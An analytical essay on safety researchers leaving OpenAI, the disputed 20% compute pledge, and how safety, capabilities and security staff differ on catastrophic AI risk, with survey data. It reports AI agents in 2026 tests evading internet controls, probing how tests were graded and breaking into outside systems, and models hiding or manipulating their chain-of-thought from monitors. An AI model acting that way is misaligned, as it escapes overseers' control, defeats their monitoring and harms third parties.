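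In July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI would honour its 20% commitment, what steps it was taking to do so and, if it would not, what percentage safety research was getting (U.S. Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise. Altman then posted that, "as we said last july", the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024), implying that it had never been promised to one team.

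He was partly right. In 2023 OpenAI assigned the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute, so Superalignment was never entitled to all of it. But OpenAI had expressly kept that problem separate from making ChatGPT safer. "Safety efforts" is a much broader category that could include filters against abusive users, and perhaps even the human-feedback training that makes a chatbot pleasant enough to sell. A company could reach 20% on that definition without giving any more compute to the researchers Leike had led. Without a breakdown by project, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has done this.

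### How OpenAI replied

Altman first replied to Leike briefly, conceding that "we have a lot more to do" and adding that "we are committed to doing it". On 18 May, Brockman posted a fuller answer, which he signed for both himself and Altman.

Brockman argued that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks early, had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and had kept improving it after release as staff learned how people misused it. He expected future systems to be harder to make safe because they would act on users' behalf. He wrote that the company did not yet know when such systems would meet its safety bar, "and it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". He wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

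Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on making future models safe to testing models under development. This is close to what the industry calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps so that problems appear, and staff can fix them, while the stakes are low. That preference is reasonable because researchers can study a model that exists, whereas Superalignment was preparing for one that did not. But iterative deployment depends on people noticing the problems, and Superalignment's founders had argued that people would stop being able to do so.

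Brockman did not mention the refused requests or the 20% pledge, although Leike's most specific complaint was about computing power. Brockman's commitment to delay releases if necessary is hard to assess because he set no threshold for doing so.

Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that several outside AI safety experts saw some merit in OpenAI's argument for integration. They thought separating the team from the rest of research might have been a problem all along, partly because it can set "us" against "them". Holmes was less comfortable with who now held power. OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee consisted of Altman and three other directors, who together made up half of the board.

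Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about near-term AGI, wrote that when enough people with a distorted view of reality are put in a room together, they fall into a "spiral of purity" until their employer pushes them aside. On this theory, OpenAI's managers had realised that the danger was exaggerated and cut the budget accordingly. But The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* pointed out that Schulman, whom OpenAI chose to replace Leike, thought that AGI might be two or three years away and that companies might need to slow down, or even agree to pause, if it came early. OpenAI would have been unlikely to pick him if it had stopped believing in the danger, though it may still have decided that other work was a better use of its chips in the short term.

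OpenAI's language later changed. When New Yorker reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Less than three years earlier, OpenAI had announced a team to prevent human extinction and recruited for it on its website.

### Who else left, and what they said

Kokotajlo became the most outspoken of those who left. He had joined in 2022 hoping that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and he told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in its leaders. OpenAI was then asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which by his account in The Decoder cost him at least 85% of his family's net worth. Altman later said that he had not known about the clause, that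 it embarrassed him, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares.

That sacrifice makes it hard to believe that Kokotajlo was exaggerating for money, but it doesn't make him well informed about everything he later discussed. In August 2024 he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had worked on the long-term safety of AGI and about 16 were left, which would mean about 14 departures, or 47%. This roughly matches the public record. Goldman named eight people besides Sutskever and Leike who had recently left, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* had already counted those two and five others, for a total of 15. But the percentage depends on whom Kokotajlo counted in the original 30, and he had left four months earlier.

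The list of leavers now included Schulman. He had held Leike's old role for about three months.

Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". He suspected that most of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, though he could not speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks, and said that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This claim is more useful than most because it can be tested: if it is true, there should be drafts that OpenAI delayed, softened or blocked. He produced none, perhaps because he was still bound by confidentiality agreements from when he was hired. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record and thought rigorous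 debate crucial, but neither confirmed nor denied the chilling effect.

Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, left in February without giving a public reason. When asked for one, he replied "no comment". In August, he and Kokotajlo wrote to a Californian state senator that OpenAI's objections to a proposed AI safety law did not seem to be in good faith.

Both men signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that AI companies knew far more about the dangers than they shared, and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from telling anyone else. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, since it mostly protects people who report crimes and many of these risks were legal.

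The signatories asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to let staff speak openly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also wanted protection for employees who published confidential information after every other route had failed. They mentioned risks from inequality to extinction but didn't estimate how likely any of them was, so an employee who thought extinction very unlikely could have signed.

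All four current OpenAI employees on the list signed anonymously. The only person who signed by name while still working at a frontier lab was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. This difference is weak evidence that OpenAI's staff were more afraid than DeepMind's, because the numbers are tiny, but the signatures show that at least four people who had stayed at OpenAI agreed with some of those who had left.

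Critics said the letter lacked detail. Platformer noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories had a good excuse, because they were complaining about agreements that stopped them from giving details, but the letter still didn't help readers judge how bad things were.

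### What about the people who stayed?

Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that the departures showed the company had stopped taking safety seriously. He wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI safety, because it had the best models to study and a great deal of money. Researchers who sincerely believed in the danger would therefore leave only if the company had given up on the work. He added that Sutskever and Leike were not trying to hold on to obsolete jobs, since they could easily have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable.

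Salib's argument is decent evidence about how OpenAI treated Superalignment, but it wrongly assumes that either OpenAI had turned against safety or the people who left were deluded. A researcher may also leave because a rival can offer more chips, or because he helped fire a chief executive who then returned. Salib treats Sutskever's departure as a warning, though Sutskever had just said he was confident in OpenAI. Kokotajlo had friends who still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, some on similar projects in new teams. They may have shared his fears but judged that they could do more good by staying.

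People who leave a company can give a misleading picture of their colleagues' views, even if every one of them is honest. Suppose 20 of Kokotajlo's 30 people were alarmed by the company's direction, and 12 of those 20 left, along with 2 of the other 10. Then 86% of the leavers were alarmed, compared with 50% of those who stayed and 67% of the original group, though nobody had changed their mind. A reporter who interviewed only the leavers would think the group had been almost unanimous. These proportions are invented, but some effect of this kind is likely whenever unhappy people are more inclined to quit.

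Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, reported that dozens of people still worked on AI safety at OpenAI after Leike left, and asked whether they shared his concerns and felt able to say so. Nobody has published a good answer. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced her departure that same week, wrote that technology companies can weaken their critics by sowing division among the people who raise concerns. She seemed to mean the teams working on ethics, safety and governance, which suggests that those who stayed may not have had one shared view.

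Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and what people have an incentive to believe, so it's no surprise when staff conclude that humanity needs their company to win. He may be right, but he was explaining why his former colleagues disagree with him, and he offered no survey or interviews to support his explanation.

These statements reveal least about what capabilities staff thought. Other teams were using the chips that Superalignment wanted, and none of their engineers publicly explained why their projects should come first. They might have considered Leike's team a waste of hardware, or been sorry to see it go. Many of them may well not have known that executives had refused its requests.

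## How do the two groups describe catastrophic risk?

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, an unsigned statement of the company's approach from early 2025, is the closest thing to a public case for the capabilities and product side. Safety staff may have helped write it, and some product managers may disagree with it. Safety researchers mostly speak for themselves, often when they are leaving. Any comparison is therefore between a company's official position and the opinions of individuals, many of them unhappy.

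The two sides answer five questions differently, at least on average. Plenty of people would reject the answers in their own column.

| Question | Common answer from safety staff | Common answer from capabilities and product staff |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count as safety? | Above all, loss of control | Mostly misuse, self-harm and unreliable products |
| Who has the burden of proof? | Whoever wants to build or release | Whoever wants to delay |
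| What counts as evidence? | Theory and laboratory demonstrations, as well as observed harm | Mostly testing and real-world use |
| How soon is the danger? | Within years | Within years, but in manageable steps |
| What is the remedy? | Slow down until the methods work | Release, learn and fix |

### Which harms count as safety?

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, published an account of working at OpenAI after he left in 2025. He had stayed just over a year, but the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in that time, which put him among the longest-serving 30% (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*).

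French-Owen wrote that safety got more attention at OpenAI than readers of AI safety forums might guess, and that many people worked on it. Most of the work he saw dealt with what he called practical risks: hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, self-harm, bioweapons and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Some people worked on "theoretical" risks, such as AI systems seeking power or rapidly improving themselves, but he didn't think these were the focus.

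His categories don't match the size of the harm. He counts a bioweapon as practical, even though it could kill millions of people. He seems to have sorted dangers by how easily an engineer can picture them happening.

An OpenAI employee who works on extinction risk broadly confirmed this picture in a forum discussion of French-Owen's account, saying the company didn't do much work on it. The employee thought that OpenAI's use of "safety" was closer to the everyday meaning than the forum's, but that the forum's meaning was more useful for making the future go well.

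OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* uses "safety" in its everyday sense, which includes directing a distressed user to a crisis line and cutting off someone who seems to be planning violence. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), specialists originally used the term much more narrowly, for the long-term alignment and control of AGI, but its meaning later widened to cover malicious use.

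Altman was referring to that older tradition when he told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes" "don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", as Tech Brew quotes him. He added that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* took the remark as the reason so many safety researchers had left. That explanation is thin, since Altman didn't say which of the researchers' claims, if any, he thinks are false.

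In its 2025 statement, OpenAI lists three kinds of failure: human misuse, misaligned AI and social disruption. It says that misaligned AI might undermine human control, and that the worst outcomes include "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". The OpenAI press officer who said of existential safety, "That's not, like, a thing", was therefore wrong about the company's stated concerns. The remark is weak evidence of what researchers do, and slightly better evidence of which phrases people at OpenAI were used to hearing.

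### Who has to prove what?

In 2019 OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2, an early language model that looks weak today, so it held back the full version and released it in stages over several months. In its 2025 statement, the company described this as an example of "outsized caution" that had made sense when it expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and objected to this version of events. In Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025), he says none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned, which it now calls iterative deployment. Brundage suspected the company was setting up a burden of proof that requires "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone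 acts on people's concerns.

A writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants the burden of proof to fall on AI companies. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if a company announces that it is building something far smarter than people, doesn't know how to control it and thinks it could cause extinction, it should have to demonstrate that everyone will survive.

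Brundage read a lot into one passage about GPT-2. Elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI says that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. Its Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards once a model reaches the High threshold, whether or not anyone has been hurt. In practice, a worried employee has to make the case for delay until a model reaches that threshold, after which the people who want to launch it have to show that their safeguards are good enough. It is therefore worth arguing over where the threshold is set and which tests decide whether a model has crossed it.

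### What counts as evidence?

OpenAI says it learns from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". That wording doesn't rule out theory, and the company also says it looks for dangerous behaviour in secure test environments before anyone has seen such behaviour in the real world. But Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be giving up on mathematical proof of safety in favour of testing, and that he found it strange to rely less on any tool that might help.

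The MIRI writer argues that theory can draw on existing evidence. Humans spread around the world over the last 50,000 years, and many large animals went extinct at about the time people reached their regions. This supports the principle that more intelligent creatures have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones, and nobody needs to build a superintelligence to test it again. The analogy is reasonable but loose, because AI systems are trained to be helpful to people, while early humans had no such training toward other animals. It gives a reason to worry but can't be used to calculate the size of the risk.

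The MIRI writer also compares OpenAI's talk of uncertainty to a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement. That seems unfair, because researchers in 1954 had data on smokers with lung cancer, and nobody has comparable data on extinction by AI.

By the summer of 2026, people had some evidence of models getting out of their developers' control. Hall (2026) reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Hundreds of AI agents took part, trying to find out how the test was graded, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*.

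A year earlier, French-Owen would presumably have called this a theoretical risk. Employees who trust only observed harm now have an example of it. The remaining disagreement is about how far to extrapolate from a break-in at one company to a catastrophe.

### How soon, and what should anyone do?

The two groups expect huge changes on a more similar schedule than their reputations suggest, but they feel very differently about them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that AGI would start to transform the world within a few years, and that the world would probably end up more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI and left in late 2024, said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". In a post covered by Nolan (2025) in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, he wrote that when he thought about raising a family or saving for retirement,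 he wondered whether humanity would last that long.

By September 2026 the warnings had become more specific. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, was talking about extinction within a decade. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI might be able to take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. Someone who works on self-harm or fraud would give an even earlier date, because those harms are already happening.

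Adler said that even if a lab wants to build AGI responsibly, its rivals can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. He thought this made it less likely that anyone would solve alignment in time, and he asked the labs to be candid about what regulation could stop the race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, was harsher, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly".

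OpenAI said in 2025 that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". An engineer who believes this will think that a colleague who wants to delay a launch would also delay the lessons that make the next model safer. Adler, by contrast, thinks the launch would give rivals another reason to hurry.

### The case for releasing models in steps

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment depends on four premises.

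1. AI improves in fairly small steps, so each model resembles the one before it.
2. Real users expose problems that theory and laboratory tests miss.
3. The harm at each step is small enough to recover from.
4. The company fixes what it finds, and society adapts, before the next step.

If these are all true, a company that releases models as it develops them will have years of practice by the time it builds AGI, its most dangerous model, while a company that keeps everything secret will have none.

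The premise about real users is hard to dispute, because no test team can think of everything that 100 million people will type. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected that the public bears the risk, since people may encounter a harmful ability before the company has dealt with it. He called this "reckless experimenting on the public". His complaint about fairness is serious, but the company could still be learning a great deal from those users.

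The premise about small steps is much weaker. Trager pointed out that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often, with small changes each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from earlier ones. MIRI's writer added that forecasters call progress "continuous" when it follows the existing trend, which can be extremely steep. OpenAI described a gradual process that would also fit centuries of change into a few years.

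OpenAI's own chief scientist, Pachocki, has since made that premise harder to defend. He says in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that if development continues on its current path, the next few years will probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones. If so, lessons from one model may soon be out of date.

A company also needs time to act on its lessons. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that anyone who waits for visible effects before responding to exponential growth will inevitably respond too late. Suppose the damage from some kind of AI fraud doubles every four months, and a good defence takes a year to build. A company that starts when the damage reaches $10 million a month will finish when it is $80 million a month. It could do better by acting on the trend, but it would then be spending money on a problem that still looks small, which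 colleagues may call alarmist.

OpenAI concedes that future models may carry unacceptable risks. It says it might then limit a model to trusted users, deploy it only in restricted settings, or release tools and technologies the AI had developed but not the AI itself. These are sensible precautions, but keeping a model away from customers doesn't help if it can do damage from inside the laboratory, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test.

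### Does safety research need frontier models?

Many capabilities staff also argue that nobody can learn to control powerful AI without powerful AI to study. Jakub Pachocki, for example, says that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been linked to progress in AI as a whole.

His best example is chain-of-thought monitoring. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing the model for what it writes there, so training gives it no direct reason to hide a bad intention, and staff can read the steps to check what it is trying to do. Nobody could have developed this technique before reasoning models existed.

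He also argues that stronger models could help with the research and defend computer systems against other AI. He thinks a lab has to stay at the frontier to influence how AGI turns out, which is why OpenAI sought far more computing power than it first planned.

Superalignment's leaders would have agreed with much of this, since they planned to build an AI that could do alignment research. Capabilities staff have never been the only ones to claim that safety work needs strong models. The OpenAI employee who discussed French-Owen's account said that the company encourages safety research that also makes models more capable, and that colleagues were generally confused by the idea that a safety project might be better if it didn't.

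One objection is that researchers' need for a frontier model to study justifies having one, but not hurrying to build the next. They could keep learning from the current model for another year. Waiting works only if rival labs also wait, or if being a year behind doesn't matter much.

Another objection is that capability progress can undermine the tools it creates. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. They also mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise.

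MIRI's writer challenges the hope that AI will solve alignment for us. Nobody knows whether AI will become able to do that before it becomes able to cause a global catastrophe. The plan fails if a model becomes dangerous well before it becomes a useful alignment researcher. If the model becomes useful first, the plan might work, provided that the lab notices and stops before the model becomes dangerous.

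Pachocki accepts part of this. He considers the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, but says it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

### The case that some failures are permanent

Safety staff who want proof before release usually rely on an argument like this:

1. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong aims could kill everyone or take control for good.
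2. Nobody could learn from that failure and try again.
3. Good behaviour in weaker models, or in tests, doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a stronger model with real power.
4. Nobody knows in advance which model will be the first that could do it.

Developers therefore need strong evidence that such a model is safe before they build or release it, because they will not be able to patch it afterwards.

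Under the second premise, a risk that looks tolerable for one release can look intolerable over many. Suppose a company releases 20 models, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure. It will most likely have no failures, but there is an 18% chance of at least one. The company would learn something from a repairable failure, but a permanent one would end the whole enterprise, along with everybody's ability to learn from it.

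Critics mostly dispute the first premise. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, so most releases today are fairly easy to reverse. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is an exception because anyone may have kept a copy. The usual reply is that a model good enough at hacking could copy itself elsewhere. This was fairly speculative in 2023, but it is less so now that Pachocki expects AI agents to be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure.

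The Hugging Face breach offers some support for the third premise. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to one limit by not trying to trick people into helping them, but they went beyond their task in ways that violated the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. Their training carried over only partly to the new situation, and he says researchers have no satisfactory theory to predict which part will.

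Pachocki, however, says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is evidence that OpenAI's methods can improve with practice. He also warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep ahead of intelligence.

A different objection is that the argument sets no standard of proof. Joshua Achiam, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a November 2023 thread that safety is "about acceptable risk" (Achiam, 2023). He thought there was no single level above which everything is safe, only degrees of risk that the people affected have to negotiate. Safety staff who accept some risk have to say how much. If they demand certainty instead, no company will ever release anything, and patients will wait longer for any medicines that AI might have helped to find.

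The argument for releasing models in steps and the argument that some mistakes are permanent can both be right, about different models. Learning by trial and error works well for mistakes that people survive. The two camps disagree about whether those mistakes will give enough warning of the ones people would not survive. Someone who expects a series of breaches like Hugging Face's, each a little worse and each well understood, can reasonably favour release. Successful launches, however many there are, will not reassure people who expect a capable model to behave well only until it no longer has to.

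### People who don't fit

Pachocki, who runs research at a company that sells AI, is as worried as many safety staff. By his account, he and a colleague stayed at the office one night in mid-2023, after the first results that convinced him reasoning models would scale. They ignored the benchmark numbers and tried to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetimes. Three years later he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs share safety standards, and he wants governments, auditors or international bodies to enforce those standards.

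He also says OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because he thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier. A sceptic could fairly point out that he continues the work despite his worry. He would probably answer that stopping alone would leave the work to others, which is the problem Adler described from the safety side.

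Altman is harder to assign to either group because his language has changed so much. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015 and signed a public statement on the subject in 2023. In 2026, after a week of violence, he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI.

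Optimists on the safety side are less visible. Sutskever said he was confident in OpenAI even as he left it. In a thread, Achiam praised Altman for neither exaggerating nor playing down the risks, including existential ones. But the thread is three years old and appeared within days of Altman's return to the company, when many employees had reasons to show support, so it is weak evidence of how alignment researchers feel in 2026.

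### Security staff have a third view

Security staff protect systems from attackers, so they worry about someone stealing a model, poisoning its training data or tricking it into breaking its rules. A Stanford course on AI gives alignment a timeline of years to decades and describes security as "immediate and operational". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Frontier* reports that many security professionals are most concerned about protecting the labs and their models, and about the use of AI in attack and defence.

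The professions don't share much vocabulary. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, someone who sells AI security advice describes translating between people who talk about alignment and control and people who talk about compliance, threat models and risk registers. By this account, most organisations would pay to discuss data privacy and reputational damage but not long-term dangers, even though these terms often described the same problem.

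Some security specialists find talk of extinction hard to take seriously. In *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026), Rob T. Lee proposed testing whether people believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade by asking who is cashing out a retirement account. He knew of nobody. This is a poor test, because someone who believed that would still see a 90% chance of needing the money. Adler had at least wondered aloud how much to save.

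Others doubt the labs' motives. An interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) said that a "healthy minority" of security researchers are skeptical of the companies' accounts of rogue AI, and agreed that such disclosures could be a way of showing off. The interviewee also insisted that the safety problems were real and already here. By October, people were also arguing about who should decide whether a system is safe, according to the summary of Booth's *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (2026).

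Most of these specialists work outside the frontier labs, so their views are only a rough guide to what the labs' own security staff think. But everybody was interpreting the same event, the Hugging Face breach. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the AI safety community largely saw it as a crisis for alignment and expected the problem to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security firm Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". He thought alignment looked much harder than his own work, and saw that as a reason to start with better security practices.

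Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less sure that the old practices would be enough, because security teams developed them against human attackers. Aggarwal expects that ten thousand smart, motivated agents, working together without needing sleep, will eventually find a way in.

Anthropic has attributed its own incidents to both operational mistakes and the models' behavior. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it blamed operations more than alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Better network settings would have prevented all four break-ins but wouldn't have changed what the models were willing to do with internet access.

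## How far apart are the two groups' estimates of the risk?

Nobody appears to have published a survey in 2025 or 2026 that reports, by role, how likely frontier lab staff think a catastrophe is, so the size of the gap between safety staff and capabilities staff is unknown. Surveys of related groups suggest that a typical safety researcher puts the risk between 10% and 30%, and a typical machine learning researcher puts it at about 5%. Only a handful of the respondents are known to have worked at a frontier lab.

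Named employees rarely give numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has said there is at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, counts as capabilities staff because the job was in pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced a post in which Coxon wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead, publicly agreed. So at least one capabilities researcher and one safety lead accept the same description of the danger, but their estimates could still differ widely, because "could" is compatible with both 2% and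 80%.

### What safety researchers estimate

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38%) replied. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations to pass the survey on. He published the answers in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021).

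Bensinger asked two questions about how likely the future was to have "drastically less" value than it might have had. The median answer was 20% when the cause was too little technical safety research, and 30% when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

We can learn little about the labs from these answers. Nobody who replied gave DeepMind as an affiliation, and 17 people gave no affiliation. The survey went only to people working on long-term risk, so we can't compare their answers with those of ordinary capabilities staff. Even among the safety researchers, answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

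In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his first question. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 respondents who roughly fitted that description (58%) did so. He thought views had probably shifted in between, but that the result also cast some doubt on his original claim. If someone in the field can overestimate how alarmed safety researchers are, lab staff outside it can too.

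Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had surveyed much of the same field nine months earlier for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They asked 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations, and 75 (56%) replied. None of the organisations named was a frontier lab. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The question covered every way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so the answers should have been higher than those to Bensinger's question, which named particular causes, but they were lower. The two surveys defined catastrophe differently, which may explain some of this, but a difference of 10 or 20 points between two surveys of one small community is big enough to hide most plausible gaps between teams at a lab.

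Both surveys are older than ChatGPT. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. This estimate is more recent, but it comes from people whose invitations depended on their interest in the subject.

### What machine learning researchers estimate

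The best evidence about people who build AI comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, the researchers offered $50 to take a survey to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of those contacted, 2,778 people, or 15%, responded. Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

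| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Oddly, the median in the middle row is double the median in the top row. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction, so its probability can't be higher. Presumably the words "inability to control" brought a particular story to mind, which made the outcome feel more likely.

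Grace and colleagues also compared respondents in industry with those in academia. The median estimate was 5% in both groups, which is the closest anyone has come to showing that people in commercial work don't give lower estimates. But "industry" here means any company whose researchers publish at these venues, so the group could include someone at a small medical imaging firm. It also leaves out nearly all product staff, because they seldom write conference papers.

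The gap was bigger between people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, whose median was 9%, and those who had thought little about them, whose median was 5%. The 9% is almost the same as the median Clarke and colleagues got from safety researchers. One explanation is that studying the arguments persuades people. Another, which Grace and colleagues raise, is that people who are already worried spend more time thinking about the subject.

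AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Grace in October 2025, mentions a 2024 survey round whose results were still to come. The earlier rounds give some reason not to assume that the risk estimates have risen sharply since. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the medians on the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%.

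Opinion about the speed of AI progress may have shifted more. In 2023, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Three years later, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The questions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Preferences about speed also don't show how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may oppose a pause because they think it would only let a worse company take the lead, while others may find even a 2% chance intolerable and want to stop. Signatures on the 2026 Pacing the Frontier statement have the same limitation.

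### The one survey that separates safety researchers from industry

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, split respondents by the kind of work they do. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and 111 responded, about 10%. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) rather than giving probabilities. The table gives the average scores for five of the statements.

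| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

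Safety researchers and industry staff disagree about whether people overstate the risks, and their answers are two points apart on a scale that spans four. If safety and capabilities teams inside the labs were split the same way, they would be two distinct camps with a large gap between them.

There are good reasons to doubt that Field's survey represents the two groups. The percentages Field reports are consistent with about eight safety researchers and 14 people from industry. In a group of eight, one respondent switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move the average by half a point. Most of the safety researchers also came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

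The industry group also mostly doubted that existing methods can produce AGI. That view would be strange at OpenAI or Anthropic, which are trying to build AGI with those methods. Capabilities staff who expect to succeed can't dismiss the danger by arguing that the technology won't work. They might dismiss it for other reasons, but Field's industry score is a poor guide to how many do.

In the bottom row, the industry respondents disagreed even more strongly than the safety researchers with the claim that safety work wastes time. The difference is small and the groups are tiny, so it may well be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that engineers resent their safety colleagues.

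Field argues that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Respondents also rated the statements again after reading a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their answers barely changed. A short passage is a weak test, but unfamiliarity explains at most a small part of the scepticism.

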